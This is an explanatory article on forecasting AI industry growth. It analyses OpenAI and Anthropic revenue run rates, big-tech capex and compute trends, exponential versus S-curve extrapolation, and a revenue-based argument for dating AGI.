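# Growth trends and AGI in forecasts of AI compute and revenue

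## What is being forecast and how fast it has grown

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) growth predict how much money the companies that build the most capable models will earn, and how much computing power they and their suppliers will buy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, seem to take in most of the revenue from such models. Much larger firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, build many of the data centres where the models run. Investors follow these forecasts, as do AI researchers, for whom sales are a rough measure of how useful the models have become.

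Forecasters mostly reason in one of two ways. In trend extrapolation, they assume a quantity will keep growing at its past rate. If it has multiplied by g each year, the forecast for t years ahead is today's value times g^t. Forecasters can also reason from a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability that they expect to change what happens next once AI reaches it.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, after growth of at least threefold in both 2024 and 2025. If revenue keeps tripling each year, that rate will reach $315 billion in August 2027 and $945 billion in August 2028. This extrapolation doesn't depend on what the models will be able to do by then. A threshold forecast instead estimates how much revenue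 AI would earn once it reached a given level of ability. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. If AI became able to do a tenth of that work at half the price, customers would pay $2 trillion a year for it. When revenue would reach $2 trillion depends on when AI gains the required ability and how quickly employers adopt it, and last year's growth rate isn't used in the calculation.

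### Revenue

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure, while booked revenue is what a company records under accounting rules for a period that has ended. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of fees from customers who pay by use by 13 (to cover 364 days), then adding 12 times its monthly subscription income. Willison (2026) noted this formula in May, citing a Reuters Breakingviews column that relied on an unnamed source. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) described the same formula in November, in its coverage of the *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO).

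When a company is growing, its run rate is usually higher than its annualized booked revenue, because a run rate multiplies the latest weeks, which are usually the best ones. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. Its booked revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, which Ehsan scales up to about $67.8 billion a year. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who starts from one and checks the result against the other starts with an error of about a fifth.

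OpenAI had no public accounts to compare. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, based on documents for its backers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the rate was unchanged at the end of November. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts booked revenue for the third quarter at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second.

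### Capital expenditure and compute

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and management forecasts. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. It rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and forecasts available in June 2026 implied that it would roughly double that year, to $755 billion. This would bring the five companies' capex to 2.4% of US gross domestic product, up from 0.6% in 2022. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s, though the comparison is approximate because the five companies spend part of the money outside the United States.

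"Compute" means computing power, and it can refer to two quantities that may grow at different rates. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train one model. The compute stock is the computing power that a company or the world has installed at one time, which companies use to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models. A company that uses all its new chips to serve paying customers increases its compute stock without increasing its training compute.

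Analysts usually measure the stock of AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would supply the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Fewer were in use, because installation takes time. If chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were in use; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were.

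Epoch AI estimates the computing power of OpenAI alone from the electricity its data centres can draw. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had to convert those figures into roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips do more work per watt.

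### Effective compute, capability and AGI

Counting only the calculations used in training understates progress when training methods improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts give equal capability. If a new method reaches the old result with half the calculations, a training run of the same size counts double. If training compute grew fourfold in a year and algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute would grow twelvefold. The adjustment is always an estimate, because someone has to judge which older training run produced an equally capable model.

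The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI capability by test results. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, into a single score for each model. The scale has no natural zero, so growth is measured in points per year, and it makes no sense to say that one model has "twice" the ECI of another. Growth in the ECI therefore cannot be compared directly with a growth factor for revenue.

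Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but the exact definition varies by author. Some require the ability of a typical worker, and others that of an expert. Some include physical work by robots, and some require that the AI cost no more than the person it replaces. Two forecasters who agree about every existing model can still predict dates many years apart, only because one uses a stricter definition.

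The AGI hypothesis is the claim that people will build such a system. If the claim includes a date, such as "by 2030", it is false if that date passes without AGI. The undated version is much weaker, because any dated version implies it and no single year's revenue or chip orders could refute it. For example, someone might consistently assign a 20% probability to AGI by 2030 and a 90% probability to AGI at some time. Disappointing growth could then halve the first probability and barely change the second.

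### The series side by side

Anthropic's yearly revenue in the table also comes from the news article *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), its total for the first nine months of 2026 from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and the comparison with the same months of 2025 from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

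| Series | Values | Growth factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $2.1B (start of 2024), $6.5B (start of 2025), $30B (start of 2026), $105B (August 2026) | 3.1 in 2024; 4.7 in 2025; 3.5 by August 2026, a yearly pace of 7.5 | You and Bye |
| The same, to the end of October 2026 | About $131B ($81B and $50B) | 4.4 in ten months | Sum of figures from Ehsan and EconoTimes |
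| Booked revenue, Anthropic | $41M (2023), $386M (2024), $4.59B (2025), $33.2B (January to September 2026) | 9.4 in 2024; 11.9 in 2025; 13 against the same nine months of 2025 | *Anthropic's IPO*, Observer, Mint |
| Capex, five large companies | $155B (2022), $150B (2023), $226B (2024), $381B (2025), $755B (2026, forecast) | 1.0 in 2023; 1.5 in 2024; 1.7 in 2025; 2.0 in 2026 (forecast) | Wachter and Wachter |
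| Training compute, largest language models | Differs by model | 4 to 5 a year, with few data on closed models after early 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute stock, world | About 20M H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | About 3 in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute stock, OpenAI | 0.1M, 0.4M and 1.7M H100-equivalents (ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025) | About 4 a year | Epoch AI |

Capex grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2025, while the world's compute stock tripled. Part of the difference is that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same money buys more compute. Another part is that Wachter and Wachter count all the capital spending of the five companies, including Amazon's warehouses and ordinary offices. If we crudely assume that such older uses still take $150 billion a year, the remaining spending tripled from $76 billion in 2024 to $231 billion in 2025. The assumption is surely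 wrong in detail, since some of the early $150 billion already went to AI, but it shows how total capex can grow slowly even when part of it is growing fast.

### Cautions about the figures

Many of the revenue figures began as leaks. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) traced both parts of the August total, Anthropic's $65 billion to a Bloomberg report and OpenAI's $40 billion to an internal message from its co-founder Greg Brockman. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* advised readers to treat the Anthropic figure with caution because it came from one source, was based on the company's strongest month and was reported just before a share sale. The figure held up well, since a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July is consistent with booked revenue for the whole quarter, which came to $67.8 billion at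 an annual rate.

In late September, reporters citing a leak put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $70 billion, some $20 billion above the figure its backers later saw. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the gap to an arithmetic error. It says investors knew of $40 billion in August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and applied the percentage to the wrong base. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an unnamed person told CNBC that the earlier number, which CNBC gave as $68 billion, counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships so that investors could compare the company with Anthropic. Both accounts may be partly true, but $40 billion plus 70% is exactly $68 billion, which favours the arithmetic explanation.

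Many businesses buy AI through a cloud company, which keeps a share of the price, and Anthropic and OpenAI count these sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic books the full $100 as gross revenue and the $20 as a cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. OpenAI would book only the $80 it receives on a similar sale. You and Bye warn that Anthropic's practice inflates its revenue relative to OpenAI's. It also means that the combined series adds figures measured in different ways. This distorts growth factors less than levels, provided that the share of sales through cloud companies stays constant. If that share rises, gross revenue grows faster than the money the company keeps.

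Measured growth also depends heavily on the period chosen, and Anthropic in autumn 2026 is an extreme case. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. It was 46.7% higher than in the previous quarter, which would compound to a factor of 4.6 over a year. The run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, which would compound to a factor of 1.7 over a year. In October it rose by 14%, which would compound to a factor of 4.8. Anthropic cautions investors that the run rate is not a forecast, that no independent party has verified it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. According to Mint, the company also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival labs that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

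A slowdown is a fall in the growth rate of a named quantity, which may still be growing. By that definition, the two companies' combined run rate slowed in the autumn. It rose from about $105 billion in August to about $131 billion at the end of October, which is growth of roughly 2.4 to 2.9 times a year, depending on the exact dates of the August figures, down from 7.5 times a year earlier in the year. That is still close to the 2024 rate, from a base some twenty times as large as in early 2025. You and Bye had seen hints of a slowdown in August, when they found that the total had nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then taken around four months to double again. They advised against taking such calculations literally because the dates and amounts are so uncertain, and the same caution applies to the autumn estimate, which covers less than three months.

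Adding up AI companies' revenues to get an industry total counts some money more than once. If a customer pays a software firm $100 for a coding tool, the firm might pay Anthropic $60 for the model inside it, Anthropic might pay Amazon $35 for computing, and Amazon might spend $20 of that on Nvidia chips. The four companies would then report $215 of revenue between them. The research group Exponential View tries to remove this double counting, and You and Bye cite its estimate of about $175 billion a year for all generative AI in June 2026. On the investment side, Wachter and Wachter found that they could add the spending of smaller data-centre owners such as CoreWeave to that of the five giants without double counting, because the giants record their payments to those firms as running costs, not capex. This added only $38 billion in 2025, including spending by the AI company xAI.

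One company's growth can also come at another's expense. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, but it was catching up with OpenAI, which still earned nearly three times as much that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). The two companies' combined run rate rose 4.7-fold, which is a safer guide to demand for AI than Anthropic's ninefold rise. Similarly, OpenAI's stock of compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, so OpenAI's share of the total was rising, which can't continue forever.

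### The loop between revenue and compute

Revenue, investment, compute and capability reinforce one another in what You and Bye call the compute feedback loop. Revenue attracts investment, which pays for compute. Companies use that compute to train better models and serve more customers, and better models bring in more revenue. Anthropic's accounts contain evidence on most of these links.

Investors watch run rates as the clearest signal of demand, and they paid accordingly in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to *Anthropic's IPO*. That is more than twice what the company had earned in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all of them for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest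 is spread over the years to 2045. New models bring in revenue quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). How much compute improves the models is harder to see in financial accounts, because algorithms and data improve at the same time.

The feedback between compute spending and revenue is visible in a single company's quarterly figures. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. For the third quarter, PYMNTS gives revenue of $1.70 per dollar of compute, which implies spending of about $10 billion. Revenue in the three quarters was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, or between $1.60 and $1.90 per dollar of compute. Each drives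 the other, because new customers require chips and new chips let the company accept more customers. Running short of compute is costly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss, which followed a profit of $974 million in the second, to compute that Anthropic had bought on short terms.

Revenue, capex and compute each grew partly because the others did, so extrapolations of the three are not independent evidence. If each has tripled and three separate extrapolations all point to another tripling, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the forecasts share most of their assumptions and will tend to fail together. Extrapolating revenue assumes that somebody will build the data centres, and forecasting data centres assumes that somebody will pay for them.

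A company with tens of billions in new outside capital can keep buying chips through several weak quarters, so compute may keep growing for a time after revenue slows. Capital spending is therefore partly a forecast, because executives are betting on future sales.

Investment ties cloud providers and AI developers even more closely. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic in turn has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Some of the investors' money returns to them as cloud revenue, and Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investment. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI turned out less profitable than expected, share prices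 would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and companies would not receive the revenue they had promised one another.

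## When a growth trend can be extended

Past growth alone can't show whether this loop between revenue and compute will continue at the same rate, because growth curves that later diverge widely can look the same in their first years.

### Exponential, logistic and stacked growth

In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. Logistic growth starts the same way but has a ceiling, such as the most customers would ever spend on a product. If revenue is R, the ceiling is K and the initial growth rate is r, the growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − R/K). At 1% of the ceiling, revenue grows at 99% of its initial rate. At half the ceiling, it grows at half that rate, and near the ceiling it almost stops growing. People often call the curve an S-curve because of its shape.

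The table compares the two for an imaginary product whose revenue starts at $1 billion a year and at first triples annually. The logistic version has a ceiling of $1 trillion.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth factor that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3B | $3.0B | 2.99 |
| 2 | $9B | $8.9B | 2.98 |
| 3 | $27B | $26B | 2.95 |
| 4 | $81B | $75B | 2.85 |
| 5 | $243B | $196B | 2.61 |
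| 6 | $729B | $422B | 2.16 |
| 7 | $2,187B | $686B | 1.63 |

After four years, the exponential path and the path that slows down differ by only 7%, which is less than the error in many leaked revenue figures. After six years, the exponential path is 73% higher. The data would therefore be enough to tell which path is right only at about the time the slowdown arrives.

Stacked S-curves are a third possibility. Each new product or ability starts its own S-curve before the previous one flattens, and if each ceiling is much higher than the last, the total grows in uneven steps around an exponential trend. You and Bye think growth often works this way, which leaves open how many more steps AI has ahead. Stacked curves fit the revenue data well, since revenue jumped after ChatGPT and again after coding agents improved. But they would fit almost any history, because an analyst can add another curve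 wherever growth picks up.

The same problem arises with measures of capability. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits several curves to METR's data. An S-shaped curve has by far the smallest errors, and it predicts a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's exponential curve predicts ever larger gains. The paper attributes the progress of the previous two years to models' improved reasoning, so its forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of that size follows. It acknowledges that the comparison with METR's curve isn't rigorous, because the S-shaped curve has more parameters. METR has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, longer than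 for any earlier model, so the plateau had not arrived by spring 2026.

A trend that fits past data well can give little warning of a limit ahead, as OpenAI's revenue shows. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) calculates that annualised revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. It compares a model with a constant growth rate to one whose rate changes once, using a score that penalises extra parameters. Neither model had a ceiling, so the test could detect a past change in growth rate but not an approaching limit.

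Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion from the combined $30 billion leaves OpenAI with about $21 billion at the start of 2026. Growth of 3.2 times a year would have raised that to $50 billion by the end of September, the figure OpenAI's backers saw. The same growth would have brought it to $61 billion by the end of November, but the run rate was still $50 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was 20% below the company's target. Insiders blamed the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2, and customers who had not increased their spending. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts the target at about $62 billion, so OpenAI seems to have planned for growth close to its old trend. Two flat months are weak evidence about the next five years, but the trend had fitted almost perfectly until they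 began.

Bad data can also create a false break in a trend or hide a real one. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the mistaken September figure of $70 billion to OpenAI. Anyone who believed that figure would have put revenue 40% above the trend and concluded that growth was speeding up.

### What an extrapolation assumes about causes

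Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its causes will keep having the same combined effect. The compute feedback loop is one reason to expect that, but it produces constant growth only if each round brings the same proportional return. If each doubling of compute adds a smaller percentage to revenue than the last, growth slows even though each step in the loop still leads to the next.

Extrapolating a trend without some account of its causes gives absurd results for ordinary businesses too. A sandwich chain with $4 billion in sales and growth of 15% a year would outgrow the US economy in under 70 years. We can rule this out because demand for sandwiches is limited. The limit on AI revenue is harder to estimate, because AI could in principle do a large part of all paid work. Even if that limit is high, growth could slow before revenue reaches it.

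Some forecasters fall back on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that we are in the second half, so the median remaining life equals the time elapsed. For AI revenue growth that began in 2023, the rule gives roughly three more years. The reasoning is weak here because the moment isn't random. People started paying attention to AI revenue when its growth became extraordinary. The rule also leaves out what they know about chip orders and customers.

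You and Bye attribute revenue growth to progress, meaning better models, and diffusion, meaning the spread of existing AI capabilities to more users and uses. Diffusion slows considerably after a few years because the customers who benefit most have already bought the product. Growth from progress can last as long as the models keep improving. If improvement stopped tomorrow, You and Bye would still expect revenue to rise for a while. If it stopped in August 2027, after another year of brisk growth had taken combined revenue past $300 billion, they think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Rising revenue therefore doesn't prove that models are still improving.

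They leave open whether each improvement in the models starts a new diffusion curve or whether the AI market as a whole saturates. Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence on both sides. The company earns most of its revenue from very recent models, which seems to support the idea that each improvement starts a new curve. However, customers tend to move to the newest model when it appears, and many of them would have kept paying for the old one.

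The customer numbers favour diffusion somewhat more. Ehsan reports that customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. That rise of about 12.5-fold almost matches the 12.3-fold rise in quarterly revenue. If these customers' share of revenue held steady, the average large customer was spending about as much as a year earlier. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), they already include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and over 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list. The number of Fortune 500 companies at this level therefore can't double. Further growth will have to come from smaller firms or from higher spending per customer, which may require better models.

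Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* puts Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth at 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* says the slower third quarter could be a modest dip in continued exponential growth, or a sign that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products may be close to saturation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues instead that rivals had better models that summer and that growth would recover once Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's did not change, which fits thezvi's explanation. One good month can't rule out saturation, but it suggests that part of the slowdown came from customers choosing other suppliers.

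### Companies that have grown this fast

Forecasters can also ignore the causes of growth and look at how similar companies have grown. You and Bye say it is extremely rare for a technology company to grow by more than 100% a year once it earns over $1 billion. The two AI companies grew much faster than that, and then their growth accelerated.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* covers comparable US companies from the past fifty years, leaving out those that grew mainly through mergers. Four increased their revenue from less than $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google later reached $100 billion. Seven companies grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven. The median growth factor in this group was 1.3 a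 year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years. The list may be incomplete, because the author relied largely on AI chatbots to find the companies and checked only some of the results by hand.

Commentators who doubt that AI's growth is unique often mention Zoom, Moderna and Nvidia. Zoom's quarterly revenue doubled in mid-2020, from a yearly rate of just over $1 billion, but two years later it was growing by less than 10% a year. Moderna's quarterly revenue more than doubled in spring 2021 and fell sharply once demand for COVID-19 vaccines declined. The pandemic had caused a sudden rise in demand for both companies' products. Epoch AI found a similar pattern at Cheniere, which doubled its revenue in 2022 when gas prices rose, and at Gilead Sciences, which doubled its revenue in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug. Revenue at both companies levelled off and fell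 over the next two years.

Nvidia is the exception, because it slightly more than doubled its revenue in each of two consecutive years, from a base of about $28 billion. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) shows it doubling again two years later. But Nvidia's growth comes mostly from selling AI chips. That growth is a result of the same boom, so it isn't independent evidence that such booms last.

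The historical record was a poor guide to 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, while no company in Epoch AI's sample had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than five years. Comparing run rates with Epoch AI's full-year revenue figures exaggerates the difference, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. The record is more useful as a warning about how quickly growth can end. It contains few companies, and most of those that grew this fast did so because of a single event. Growth driven by repeated product improvements may last longer, though there is hardly any precedent for it at this scale.

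Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing at its past pace. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports a projection that requires revenue to grow by a factor of only about 1.6 a year from the November run rate. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic is targeting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which requires a factor of about 1.7 a year from October 2026. Companies have reasons to set cautious targets for investors, but these factors are much lower than the past factors of three or more.

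### From $105 billion to the world economy

You and Bye use a simple calculation to show how extreme the current rate is. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint. If AI revenue started at $105 billion and tripled every year, it would reach that level after t years, where 105 × 3^t = 118,000. This gives t = 6.4, or early 2033. It would take ten years if revenue doubled annually, and seventeen if it grew by a factor of 1.5 each year.

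You and Bye call the calculation very naive and say it isn't a reasonable forecast. Revenue is also a different quantity from output. They offer the calculation as a way to think about the present growth rate, which implies that within about six years, either AI revenue growth will slow or AI will dramatically reshape the economy. The calculation doesn't show which is more likely. At the present rate, AI revenue would pass $10 trillion a year in late 2030, and You and Bye think a new industry of that size would dramatically affect the world.

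An industry can also become very large even if its growth slows a great deal. You and Bye describe how AI companies' annual revenue growth might slow as they mature, from tripling to doubling, then to 50%, and finally to 20% to 30%. The table applies such a path to the August 2026 run rate.

| Years after August 2026 | Growth factor that year | Revenue with slowing growth | Revenue if it triples every year |
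|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $315B | $315B |
| 2 | 2 | $630B | $945B |
| 3 | 1.5 | $945B | $2,835B |
| 4 | 1.25 | $1,181B | $8,505B |
| 5 | 1.25 | $1,477B | $25,515B |

The slowing path passes $1 trillion early in the fourth year, about 14 months later than constant tripling would. By then the trend has clearly broken, because growth has fallen from 200% a year to 25%. But revenue still increases by between $210 billion and $315 billion every year, so the market might look almost as strong to a supplier as before. After five years, however, constant tripling gives 17 times as much revenue as the slowing path. A severe slowdown therefore rules out a forecast of a $25 trillion AI industry, but not necessarily one of $1 trillion.

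Exponential View once projected OpenAI's revenue with a similar rule, based on data from fast-growing software companies, in which the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. But in 2025 and early 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster as it got larger. The rule may still describe what happens after such a spurt, but it doesn't show when the slowing begins.

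### Compute, share and price

A company that sells access to AI models earns

revenue = compute × share of compute serving customers × revenue per unit of that compute.

If compute triples in a year and revenue grows tenfold, the product of the other two factors, the share of compute serving customers and the revenue from each unit of that compute, must grow about 3.3-fold (10/3). The share can't exceed 100%. A company that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers and the rest to train models and run experiments could multiply its revenue by 2.5 by moving all of it to customers, but it could do this only once and would have no compute left for research. After two years at these growth rates, the product of the two factors would have to be about 11 times its starting level. Even with all its compute serving customers, the company would need to earn about 4.4 times as much from each unit.

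Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, raised this objection after Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year for three years. He argued that Anthropic had managed this largely by giving customers a greater share of its compute, and that to continue, it would have to charge them more per calculation. Anthropic's run rate then tripled in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than a company can normally add chips. Kokotajlo admitted he was surprised but stood by the argument.

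The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. Sacra's ratios for the second and third quarters also make it possible to estimate spending in each quarter. These estimates replace the rougher press figures of $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of expense |
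|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5B | $4.4B | $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7B | $3.4B | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6B | $5.6B | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0B | $9.9B | $1.72 |

Comparing the first nine months of each year, revenue rose 13-fold and compute spending 4.3-fold, so revenue per dollar of compute tripled. This is close to the increase Kokotajlo thought would be hard to achieve. He was right that compute alone could not have produced such revenue growth, but he underestimated how much the other factors could rise, at least for a time.

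In the third quarter, compute spending rose by nearly 80% and revenue by less than 50%, so the ratio of revenue to compute spending fell by 17%, and all of the revenue growth came from added compute. The expensive short-term compute behind that quarter's loss may explain part of the fall. The ratio is also only a rough substitute for the two factors in the formula. It measures compute in dollars, so it changes when chips become cheaper. It also includes compute for research, so it can't be used to distinguish a larger share for customers from higher earnings on each chip.

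Even so, it helps show why revenue can't outgrow compute this quickly for long. If revenue per dollar of compute tripled again from its nine-month average of $1.77, it would reach about $5.30, and compute would cost Anthropic 19% of its revenue. After another tripling, compute would cost 6%. Margins that high would attract competitors, who could offer similar models for less. Hürriyet Daily News reports that freely downloadable models lag behind closed ones by only about four months on average. In September, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20%.

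Falling prices don't necessarily reduce revenue per unit of compute. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at constant performance fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If models also needed 97% less compute to do that work, each chip could earn as much as before. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan expects that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending if usage keeps growing at its current pace. But for revenue to grow faster than compute, the value of the work done on each chip has to rise faster than the price of that work falls.

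### What a continued trend implies

Revenue can triple under much weaker conditions than it would need to grow tenfold. If compute also triples, neither the share of compute serving customers nor the revenue per unit has to change. If the combined run rate reaches $315 billion in August 2027, we could conclude without any theory of AI that customers were paying three times as much as a year before, and that the companies had more compute, used a larger share of it for customers, or earned more from each unit.

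If AI revenue tripled in the year to August 2027, better models would not necessarily be the cause, because existing models might have spread to more firms. To infer progress from revenue, a forecaster has to show that wider adoption alone could not explain the growth, for example because most large companies were already customers and each was now paying far more. Predicting another tripling by August 2028 requires the separate assumption that the causes of growth will last another year. A forecaster also has to identify the cause of any slowdown. Revenue could fall below its trend because adoption was nearly complete, chips were scarce or models had stopped improving, and each cause would support a different forecast.

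## Dating AGI from the growth of revenue

One way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to extend a revenue trend to the date when it reaches a level that seems impossible without AGI. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, presented a short argument of this kind in early 2026. He takes it seriously but doubts one of its two premises.

### Larsen's argument

Larsen says that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to a run rate of about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may continue to grow at that rate. He assumes that the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. At tenfold growth, Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion a year later and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. AGI would therefore arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

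Larsen defines AGI as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the humans would. This requires a narrower ability than matching people at nearly all cognitive work. He thinks the argument holds for any reasonable definition of AGI.

Larsen chose $100 billion as the lower end of the range because he thought AGI in 2026 was unlikely. At the upper end, one company would earn roughly a tenth of today's world output. He thinks the whole AI industry would then be earning 50% to 100% of today's world output, and that AI worth that much would probably be AGI. He trusts this range more than any other way of dating AGI because revenue tracks what AI does in the real world. It is much harder to say which benchmark score or amount of effective compute corresponds to AGI.

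Larsen bases the lower end of his range on a judgement about dates, so the revenue figures don't support the early part of his forecast. At the upper end, he seems to overstate the size of the industry. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at almost $200 billion a year in August 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, about a third of the total. If Anthropic kept that share, earning $10 trillion would imply an industry of about $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of world output, which makes it more plausible that people would still do most of the work.

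The range is wide, but revenue growing tenfold a year would cross it in only two years. The table shows when Anthropic's revenue would reach each level at different growth rates, starting from a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

| Yearly growth factor | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Larsen's premise) | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
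| 6 | December 2026 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3 | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 1.7 (implied by Anthropic's 2028 target) | March 2027 | July 2031 | November 2035 |

At a growth factor of 1.7, the same range covers almost nine years, so the argument barely narrows down when AGI will come. Its precision depends almost entirely on the growth premise, which Larsen doubts.

### Whether tenfold growth is continuing

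Larsen expects revenue growth to slow, but he doesn't know when, and he can imagine it continuing until AGI. One reason to doubt this is that Anthropic's compute grows far more slowly than tenfold a year, as Kokotajlo points out.

So far, the growth premise has done better than its author expected. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February 2026, over $30 billion in early April and over $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison. Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have given $38 billion at the end of July and $68 billion at the end of October. The actual figures were $65 billion and $81 billion.

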